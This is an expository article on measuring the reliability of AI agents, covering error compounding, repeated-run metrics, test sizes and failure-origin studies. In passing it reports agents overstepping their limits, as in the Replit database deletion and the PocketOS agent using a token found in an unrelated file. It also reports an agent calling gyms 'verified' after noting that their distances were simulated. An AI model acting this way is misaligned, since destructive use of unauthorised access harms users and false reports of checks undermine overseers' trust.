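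The scoring rule can determine whether a model appears to recover from errors. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, gave open models chains of tool calls in which each call used the previous result. They first compared every call with a fixed list of correct values. After an error, none of 580 steps returned to the listed values. The tools computed their results from constants hidden from the models, so a model that had gone wrong could not work out the listed value. A model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would have scored the same as one that never did. Evaluators can avoid this problem by checking whether each call correctly continues from the value the model has, even if that value is wrong.

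The three-state model also predicts that an agent that has been stuck for 50 steps is as likely to recover at the next step as one that has just gone wrong. The agent that renamed an account spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. With *r* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.05, a contaminated run would stay that way for 81 steps only about twice in a million. One run selected for its strangeness proves little, but frequent loops of that length would show that some errors are much harder to escape than others, and that a single recovery rate cannot describe them all. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a related model to recorded runs. Its model has two final states, success and fatal failure, and several working states, which can have different chances of escape.

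### Errors that lead to more errors

An early error can harm later steps in two ways. The agent may carry a wrong value forward and apply correct operations to it, or the mistake in its input may make it more likely to perform later operations incorrectly. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the second effect. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored only whether the latest addition was right, so an old mistake in the total did not count against later turns.

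Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, the best open model in the main test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs continued, contrary to the assumption of a constant *p*. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models stayed close to perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

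Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Later work makes this result look less general. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested models on the Game of 24, a number puzzle, with an incorrect draft solution in the input. In cases where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, Nemotron models partly recovered, but gpt-oss-20b, which also reasons before answering, still did far worse than without the draft. Noticing an error and escaping its influence are therefore separate abilities, although the three-state model combines them in *r*. In multiple-choice tests of seven open models, *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that over 75% of wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

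How much earlier errors reduce later accuracy depends on the task. In Noorain and colleagues' chains of six calls, the small model Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right when its history was correct and 18% when it worked from its own earlier outputs. Most of the gap came from carrying wrong values forward. When the researchers gave credit for continuing correctly from a wrong value, a history containing errors reduced the model's accuracy by only about 15%, with a wide margin of error.

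Evidence from working agents also suggests that errors make later errors more likely, but it is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues cite data from SWE-agent, a coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Difficult files could produce this pattern without any self-conditioning, because they make both the first and second edits more likely to fail.

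Deleting mistakes from an agent's history can reduce self-conditioning, but it does not undo changes the agent has made elsewhere, such as in a database. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns helped models without reasoning, in a task that existed only as text. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same point. With a note that named the error and gave the correct value, the new model got 66% of the remaining items right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note. Rewriting the history so that the first agent appeared to have saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place. The recovery rate therefore depends partly on the harness, which determines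 what the model reads about earlier actions.

### A null model

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is a useful null model but not an empirically confirmed law. Engineers use a null model as a baseline and look for departures from its predictions.

Chen and colleagues find that both the timing of failures and the spread of outcomes differ from what independent errors at a constant rate would produce. Coding agents' runs can show signs of trouble before they fail, whereas a process with the same chance of failing at every step gives no warning. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run a vending-machine business over very long runs, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into loops from which it rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear connection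 to the model's context window filling up. If small errors were independent and each did limited damage, they would tend to average out over such a long run, and most runs would end with similar results.

An average success rate does not show this split. Two agents may earn the same on average even though one makes modest profits every time and the other makes large profits but is occasionally ruined. None of these models predicts which of the second agent's runs will collapse, and Chen and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers a collapse.

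## Repeated runs, and what a passed test proves

Engineers can measure how much an agent's results vary by giving it the same task many times. If it succeeds in some runs and fails in others, a single test can pass even though the agent often fails the task.

### Why two runs differ

Sampling is the most familiar reason that repeated runs differ. A setting called temperature controls how readily the system picks tokens other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same input should always produce the same output, but in practice the outputs can still differ.

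*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this remaining variation to rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

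A user's output depends slightly on how busy the server is, because the server processes several users' requests together in a batch and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Engineers often attribute the variation to the chips instead, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. According to Thinking Machines, this plays no part when a model generates text, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same results.

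The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the large open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company made the order of additions the same for all batch sizes, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

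Both birthplaces are correct, so the difference did no harm there. In an agent's run, a different phrase becomes part of the history and may lead the next tool call to search a different folder. From then on, the two runs have different inputs. Tools also add variation when a web page changes or a server times out.

Removing the randomness would make failures easier to reproduce but not rarer. An agent that deletes the wrong folder would then delete it every time it received exactly the same input. It might still behave differently if the user added a word, because the model computes its probabilities from the exact tokens in the input. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which a person would treat as the same request. An agent may carry out one and fail at the other.

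### One success or every success

Researchers summarise repeated runs in two main ways. Pass@*k* counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* runs succeeds, while pass^*k* requires all *k* runs to succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* equals *p*ᵏ. An agent with a 90% success rate therefore has a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%.

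Pass@*k* suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as code with good tests. Pass^*k* is more relevant to an agent that issues refunds, because each customer gets only one run.

The figure of 59% assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every task. Another agent might always solve nine tasks out of ten and always fail the tenth, so its average and its pass^5 would both be 90%. With an average of 90% and independent runs, pass^5 must lie between 59% and 90%. The closer it is to 90%, the more the failures are concentrated in a few tasks rather than spread over all of them. An operator can avoid giving the second agent the tasks it always fails, but can't do this with the first agent because it may fail on any task.

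*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured this gap on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They also passed the lenient test, which requires only one success in four, in every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%. The gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 8 percentage points for the best model to 80 for the worst.

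Having to get all four answers right could by itself explain most of the drop among the best models, since four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right 89% of the time. The exam tests answers rather than actions, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. Its researchers also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so 86% does not estimate reliability in everyday use. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters for agents that work from screenshots. However, an agent that clicks the wrong button may see the result and correct itself, while a model in the exam gets no feedback.

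### Fifteen models under changed conditions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran a broader study with agents that used tools. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA's validation set, whose 165 questions require web browsing, calculation and work with files. The second was the set of airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. The researchers kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys.

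Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so those ran with the providers' defaults. They then varied the conditions by having GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, often with typos and abbreviations. One program made tools time out or return errors, and another renamed data fields and changed date formats.

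#### Consistency

The study's score for outcome consistency is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*ₜ is the share of runs of task *t* that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of pass-or-fail results, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p̂* − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

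An agent that fails every run of every task therefore gets a perfect score. If it improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task drops from 1 to 0. With five runs, agents also look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of solving each task should score 0, but would average 0.2 because small samples are often lopsided by chance.

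Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely, especially on GAIA. Some of that variation may come from GAIA's use of the live web, where pages can change between runs.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. A simpler possible explanation is that weak models fail the same tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistency. The researchers offer this explanation for models that became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

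The study's overall score averages consistency, tolerance of changed conditions, and the accuracy of the agent's confidence in its own work. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while task accuracy rose steadily on both. Some of this lag would be expected as models begin to solve harder tasks, because tasks solved in only some runs lower the consistency score. This effect cannot explain the weaknesses the researchers found with other measures.

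#### Faults and rewording

Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. In the test of tool faults, the program triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success, before it returns an error. At those settings, the agent would see an error in only about 2% of calls. The result is good evidence that agents can cope with an occasional fault, but weak evidence that they can cope with a service that fails often.

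Rewording the instructions caused more problems. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the difference comes from how much freedom the task allows. An airline request leads to a small set of valid tool calls, however the customer phrases it. On the open web, a slightly different reading of the instructions can lead the agent to run a different search, and later steps build on what it finds.

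Some of the rewritten instructions were not exactly equivalent to the originals. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a published rewrite names France and Paris, which makes the task easier. If other rewrites left out a detail, part of the measured weakness would come from changed tasks rather than changed wording.

#### Confidence and rule-breaking

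After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the runs it rates at 80. Recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated than older ones, although overconfidence on τ-bench remained severe.

An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without helping a user find its failures. An agent that succeeds in 70% of runs and gives every run a rating of 70 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are the same for successes and failures. On GAIA, newer models were not noticeably better than older ones at giving lower ratings to the runs they had failed. On τ-bench they were better, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave ratings that were even modestly useful for screening out likely failures.

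GPT-4o also checked the logs for rule violations, such as failing to verify a customer's identity. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. These counts depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers list this as a limitation.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

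Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, so reliability needs its own measurement as long as agents are imperfect. If an agent fails on the same tasks every time, engineers can study those tasks or block them, but they cannot do this if it fails on different tasks each time. An agent that always succeeded would not need the separate measurement, because it would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep creating harder ones.

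The objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises. At an average accuracy of 99%, pass^5 must lie between 95% and 99%, so five runs per task can reveal little difference between agents. But in 100,000 live runs, an agent that always fails the same tasks and one that fails at random would each fail about 1,000 times, and only with the first could the operator send those tasks to a person in advance. Reliability is therefore worth measuring until failures are rare enough to tolerate on any task. The drop that Kelly and colleagues found among models with 97% accuracy suggests that models have not reached that point even on easy questions.

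Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. They answer that users can leave out measures that do not suit their purpose. An agent that issues refunds has little use for variety in the outcome, though it may benefit from trying another route when the first fails.

### Inconsistent and systematic errors

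An error that appears in every run calls for a different repair from one that comes and goes. In January 2026, researchers from an Anthropic fellowship programme and their colleagues published a way to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error.

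This ratio is easiest to understand in their coding tests, which recorded the automated checks that an agent's code passed. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If the code passes a check in a share *p* of runs, its average score falls short of the target of 1 by 1 − *p*, so bias² is (1 − *p*)². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 − *p*, the failure rate, and the variance's share of this total is *p*. Over many checks, the ratio is the chance that a second run would pass a check that the first run failed.

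Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. When they grouped the tasks by the average length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions, the variance share, which is the share of the error due to inconsistency, rose with length.

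Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task. They divided the runs at the median length and found a higher variance share in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation unrelated to the models, which is that a long argument can make more answers to a question look plausible than a short one, which may support only one or two. In coding tasks, difficulty could also be what makes a run longer, because an agent that gets into trouble takes more actions as it tries to recover. An engineer can still treat an unusually long run as a warning sign.

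The effect of model size was mixed. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. The share of their errors due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. Bias fell faster than variance as the size of these models increased.

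Critics objected most to Hägele and colleagues' conclusion that advanced AI is more likely to fail through accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, argues that the results on model size are mixed at best and cannot support predictions about far more capable systems. RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", because a model that almost never errs can have a very high ratio if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has a ratio of zero. RobertM accepts, however, that the researchers could have reported an honest result about length.

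In the comments, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, calling the link with task length "extremely robust". Another post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the ratio combines failures with different causes and remedies.

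The ratio is useful for testing if engineers read it alongside the error rate. A few runs will expose most of the agent's failures if the ratio is low, because the failures recur, but will miss many of them if it is high. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. This works for questions, but they point out that it is impractical for agents whose actions cannot be reset. An agent that sends a payment, for example, would send another on every run.

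### How many runs are enough

If an agent fails each run independently with probability *q*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce *n* runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible is then 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

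| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10,000 live runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | about 4,500 |
| 20 | 14% | about 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 300 | 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

The Princeton study used five runs. An agent that succeeds in all five could therefore still fail almost half the time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a test might require success in at least 95% of runs. An agent would need 59 successes in a row to show this with the same confidence. If one run in a long series fails, the highest plausible failure rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

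Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their measures could have exposed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release, for example by rewording the instruction not to delete the database. They did not run this test on Replit's agent, and whether it would have worked depends on how often the agent broke such an instruction. If the agent did so in one run out of ten, 30 runs would have had a 96% chance of showing the problem. At a rate of one in a thousand, 100 runs would have had a 90% chance of missing it.

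Comparing two versions of an agent takes even more runs. Suppose an update lowers the success rate from 90% to 85%. An engineer would need nearly 700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 runs of each, the worse version would often score higher by chance.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares agent tests to flaky tests, which pass in one run and fail in the next although nobody has changed the program. Programmers may simply rerun a flaky test, but doing the same with agents hides failures. If a team allows three attempts and accepts any pass, an agent that fails half the time passes 87.5% of the time. This measures pass@3, although customers will get one run each.

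These calculations assume that the tests resemble the live work. Three hundred runs of one refund request without a failure set a limit on the failure rate for that request only. If 300 requests drawn at random from live traffic each ran once without a failure, that would set a limit on the average rate across all requests but reveal little about any one of them. To estimate the overall rate on a fixed budget, an engineer should therefore test more tasks instead of repeating a few. Repeating a task helps show whether a particular failure is systematic or intermittent.

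### What to test, and what a live system adds

Runs can produce different outputs that are all correct, so a test that compares the output with one stored answer will reject some correct ones. Huo and colleagues recommend testing properties that should hold in every run. For instance, a refund should never exceed what the customer paid. Engineers can also test relations between runs, such as whether the refund amount stays the same when a request is reworded.

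τ-bench judges a run by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, which allows the agent to take any route. A test like this can miss harm done along the way, so it needs checks on the log as well. Huo and colleagues report that existing log tools are usually separate from the software that runs automated tests, so developers who spot a bad step rarely turn it into a permanent check. They also cite a finding that only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance, resilience and similar requirements.

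Tests under changed conditions find failures that repeated runs of a fixed task cannot. An agent may pass 300 runs of one instruction and fail when a customer uses an abbreviation. But testers have to think of each change in advance. Rabanser and colleagues did not test reorganised databases, new versions of a service or new document layouts, and they acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in use. Huo and colleagues say there is no accepted measure of how much of an agent's behaviour a set of tests has covered. Programmers can count how many lines of ordinary code their tests have run, but this count does not cover a model's choices.

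Engineers also have to run most of these tests on a copy of the real system, because they cannot, for example, issue the same refund to a real customer 300 times. The copy may lack whatever makes a mistake harmful. At PocketOS, the agent found a powerful token in a file unrelated to its task. In a test environment without that file, the agent could have searched for a key in every run without deleting anything, and a check of the final state would have passed each time. Engineers could partly address this by putting fake credentials in the test environment and checking whether the agent uses them.

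Traditional engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this requires agreement on what counts as a failure, a known mix of demands, and limits on the operating conditions, and that agents currently lack all three. Agents' requests, tools and data keep changing after the tests end. The researchers therefore recommend repeating tests at regular intervals and testing the effect of any update to the model, its instructions or the harness. A limit of 1% from 300 clean runs applies only to the version and conditions tested, so engineers need new runs to set a limit for the next version.

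## Where errors enter failed runs and how far they travel

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails, but finding where a run went wrong requires reading its log step by step. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs this way and released a benchmark, TRAVERSE. Wang and colleagues, who examined the run with the renamed account, also analysed 95 failed runs in more detail.

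### What counts as a first mistake

Most of Rahman and colleagues' runs (1,851) come from Terminal-Bench, where an agent solves tasks by typing commands in a Linux terminal. Another 565 come from SWE-bench and related sets of software repair tasks, and 102 from BixBench, a set of biological data analysis tasks. Rahman and colleagues call the terminal tasks "computer use", a term that usually means clicking and typing in windows on a screen. The agents in the software and terminal runs used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

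A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to a decision that changes something, so reading a file does not count. The decision must be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. It must also take the agent off every path that could still solve the task. The last condition, taken literally, would make recovery impossible, but the annotators evidently applied it more loosely, because agents solved 343 tasks after making a mistake.

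Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 between the first two on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was.

For the software and terminal runs, Rahman and colleagues took step labels from existing collections and checked them. One source was *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators could see the correct solution and worked backwards from the failing test to the decision that caused it. Someone who knows how a run ended may find it hard to judge a step only on the information the agent had at the time, so some labels may be harsher than the definition allows.

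### After the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that the runs divide as follows:

| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one labelled mistake | 343 | 783 |
| No labelled mistake | 804 | 588 |

Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, which is the paper's measure of recovery. Based on a language model's review of their later reasoning, agents never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5% of these runs. When they did notice one, it was usually because of an error message. They noticed a mistake without a visible failure in only about one run in seven.

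In 72.6% of the runs with a mistake, the agent carried on with new actions or declared the task done. The paper describes a "failure signature" in which the agent fails to notice the mistake, does not recover from it and carries on. Each of these problems is common, but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of runs with a mistake, less than the 19% expected if they were independent.

Among runs with a mistake, agents recovered in 72% of the software runs but only 19% of the terminal runs. Terminal runs make up about three quarters of the total, so they lower the overall recovery rate. With equal numbers of each, that rate would have been about 45%.

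The 588 failed runs without a labelled mistake make up 43% of all failures. Rahman and colleagues describe these as diffuse failures that build up over several weak decisions. In some of them, the annotators may have missed a mistake, or the agent may have made reasonable choices but been unable to solve the task. Any method that attributes a failure to a single step will give a misleading answer when the failure is truly diffuse.

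### The software steps as a two-state chain

In the software runs, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Suppose that the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. If *w* is the long-run share of wrong steps in software, then

*w* = 0.030(1 − *w*) + 0.404*w*

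which gives *w* = 0.030/0.626, or 4.8%. The actual share was 737 of 17,117 steps, or 4.3%. This close match does not confirm the model, because the two rates come from the same steps as the total. Apart from small effects at the start and end of runs, the equation would hold for any sequence of labels.

A correct step follows a wrong one 59.6% of the time, so the model predicts that an unbroken series of wrong steps lasts 1/0.596, or about 1.7, steps on average. The chance that the *k*th step after a wrong one is also wrong is 0.048 + 0.952 × 0.374ᵏ, where 0.374 is the difference between the error rates after a wrong step and after a correct one. Judged by the labels alone, an agent is therefore back to normal within about five steps. The chance of an error falls from 40% at the next step to 10% at the third and 5.5% at the fifth, close to the long-run average of 4.8%.

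But an agent can return to correct steps without having repaired the damage, because the label applies to the agent's decision, given what it knew, and not to the state of its files. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,794 terminal runs, describes an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 its command to enter the repository failed without printing an error, so the agent wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when git reported that the folder was not a repository.

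Writing the next page is reasonable if the agent has good grounds to think it is in the right folder, but only a step that goes back to the cause can move the earlier pages. The 59.6% is therefore not the recovery rate *r* in Wang and colleagues' three-state model, where a run stays contaminated until somebody removes the error. Li and Cai found a similar gap on τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks. Qwen3-8B later repaired 17% of its wrong steps but corrected every error in only 3% of the runs that contained any.

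As with SWE-agent's failed edits, hard tasks could explain the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% even if mistakes don't cause one another. The data allow a partial test of this. Only 259 of the 565 software runs contained a mistake. If those runs were of average length, about 9% of their steps were wrong. If the mistakes were also independent and spread evenly over those runs, a wrong step would be followed by another about 9% of the time, far below 40%. Mistakes must therefore cluster more tightly, either because they lead to others or because some runs, or some parts of a task, are much harder than the rest.

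Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent if the run ends on a step labelled correct. They found that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs were silent, though a figure caption in the paper gives 83.5%. A high share is expected because more than 95% of all software steps were correct. In failed software runs, however, the last step was correct only 70.7% of the time, so it was wrong more often than an average step. A failed run with no labelled mistakes also counts as silent, and such runs could account for about half of the total. The figure is still a good reason not to judge a run by its last step.

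### Origins and symptoms

To find out what kinds of mistake start a failure, Rahman and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort 6,967 mistakes into 78 types in ten families and label each as new or a consequence of an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but 24% of first mistakes. Planning and reasoning mistakes together made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes.

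An engineer who starts with the most frequent errors in a log would look first at rejected commands, but many of these follow from a false belief several steps earlier. The judge classed only 35% of action mistakes as new, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes; the rest were consequences of something earlier. So were more than half of the planning mistakes. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

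These results depend on which model classifies the mistakes. When a second model classified the same ones, its agreement with the first (kappa) was 0.66 on the family of mistake and 0.64 on whether a mistake was new, but only 0.30 on the exact type. The broad contrast between actions and reasoning is therefore better supported than the paper's finding that a flawed overall strategy was the most common single mistake.

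Wang and colleagues also found that most failures start with a wrong decision or belief. Of their 95 failed runs, 88 come from Who&When, a collection in which teams of agents answer questions, often by searching the web. The original fault was a wrong decision in 42% of the runs and a fabrication in another 26%. In 11%, an agent misread or ignored something it had received. The fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was 67% of the run's length.

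Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,184 failed terminal runs. The error that determined the outcome came at a median of step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps, and its first visible sign came around step 16. In 58% of these runs, the agent already had, or could easily have checked, the information it needed to avoid the error. The most common cause was an unverified assumption about the task or the system. One agent, told that the program `sudo` was not installed, concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder and created it somewhere else.

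In TRAVERSE's failed runs, the first mistake came later in software repair than in terminal work. It came at a median of step 14 in the software runs and step 7 in the terminal runs, although the runs had similar median lengths of 23 and 24 steps. One likely reason is that agents start a repair by reading code, which never counts as a mistake under Rahman and colleagues' definition. An early check would therefore catch more faults in terminal work than in software repair.

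### Evidence that agents did not use

In 68 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the run failed. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the fault entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs and left it unused in 60 of the 68 (88%). In 41 of those 60, they had it in their input and never mentioned it, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and continued anyway. In one case, an agent that was supposed to check a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

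In 29 runs, an agent, tool or checker flagged a problem. The systems usually retried or made a new plan, but they never completely removed the wrong information. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the assumption behind the previous one, so the systems repeated the same loop in another form.

Claude, a language model, made all of these annotations, with one instance reading each log. Wang and colleagues had no human annotators check a sample, so the study has no measure of agreement comparable to Rahman and colleagues' kappa. As a partial check, they compared the origins with the steps that Who&When's human annotators had marked as decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 59% of runs. They need not match exactly, because a fault can enter a plan well before the step that acts on it. Some of the Who&When runs ended in a content-filter crash, which makes it harder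 to determine what the agents did wrong.

The sample is also limited to failed runs, so it leaves out any run in which an agent notices contrary evidence, corrects itself and gives the right answer. The 88% is therefore the share of unused evidence among failures, and agents in general may ignore evidence much less often.

Zhao and colleagues also studied 610 successful runs, which provide the missing comparison with failed ones. Error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

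Part of this gap may come from how the researchers counted responses. In failed runs, they counted only responses made before the annotators judged the run beyond recovery, which was a median of one step after the decisive error. Successful runs had no such cutoff. Still, the difference is large, and Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in software and terminal runs, where 40% of steps in unsolved runs were ineffective, compared with 22% in solved runs. Exploration was almost as useful in the unsolved runs as in the solved ones. The agents in the failed runs had gathered much of the information they needed but had not turned it into the right changes.

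Unused evidence also limits how much a backup of the agent's state can help. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had spread to state shared by several agents.

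Nobody restored these runs to an earlier step to see what would happen, and an agent that samples its output may choose differently the second time. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with EvoCUA-32B, a model that operates desktop programs, by restoring failed tasks to the step before the error and letting the model continue. When the model had only a few attempts, it solved more tasks this way than by starting again from the beginning. The experiment assumes that someone has located the error and can restore the whole computer exactly. Exact restoration is often impossible outside a test environment.

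### Feedback from the environment

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between software and terminal tasks to the feedback agents receive. Software agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of cases, but still solved most tasks. A failing test or error message shows that the code is wrong, and a passing test confirms the repair. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed that something was wrong but had less help finding and confirming a fix.

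Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery in either domain. On terminal tasks, agents recovered in 18% of the runs where they noticed the mistake and 16% of the runs where they didn't. In software, the two rates were equal. Combining the domains would falsely suggest that noticing a mistake makes recovery less likely, because agents noticed more mistakes on terminal tasks, where they rarely recovered.

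Feedback is a plausible explanation, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. Terminals print error messages too, and errors in the terminal tasks may have been harder to recover from. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and differences between domains "directional" because these rest on smaller samples.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) supports part of the explanation with an experiment that introduced faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The agents recognised that something was wrong in 91.3% of trials when a tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. Some of these detections were probably false alarms, because the agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault. Asking the agents to check every result did not close the gap. The experiment shows that clear errors get more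 attention, but not that attention leads to recovery. Only the complete absence of a tool clearly reduced the recovery rate.

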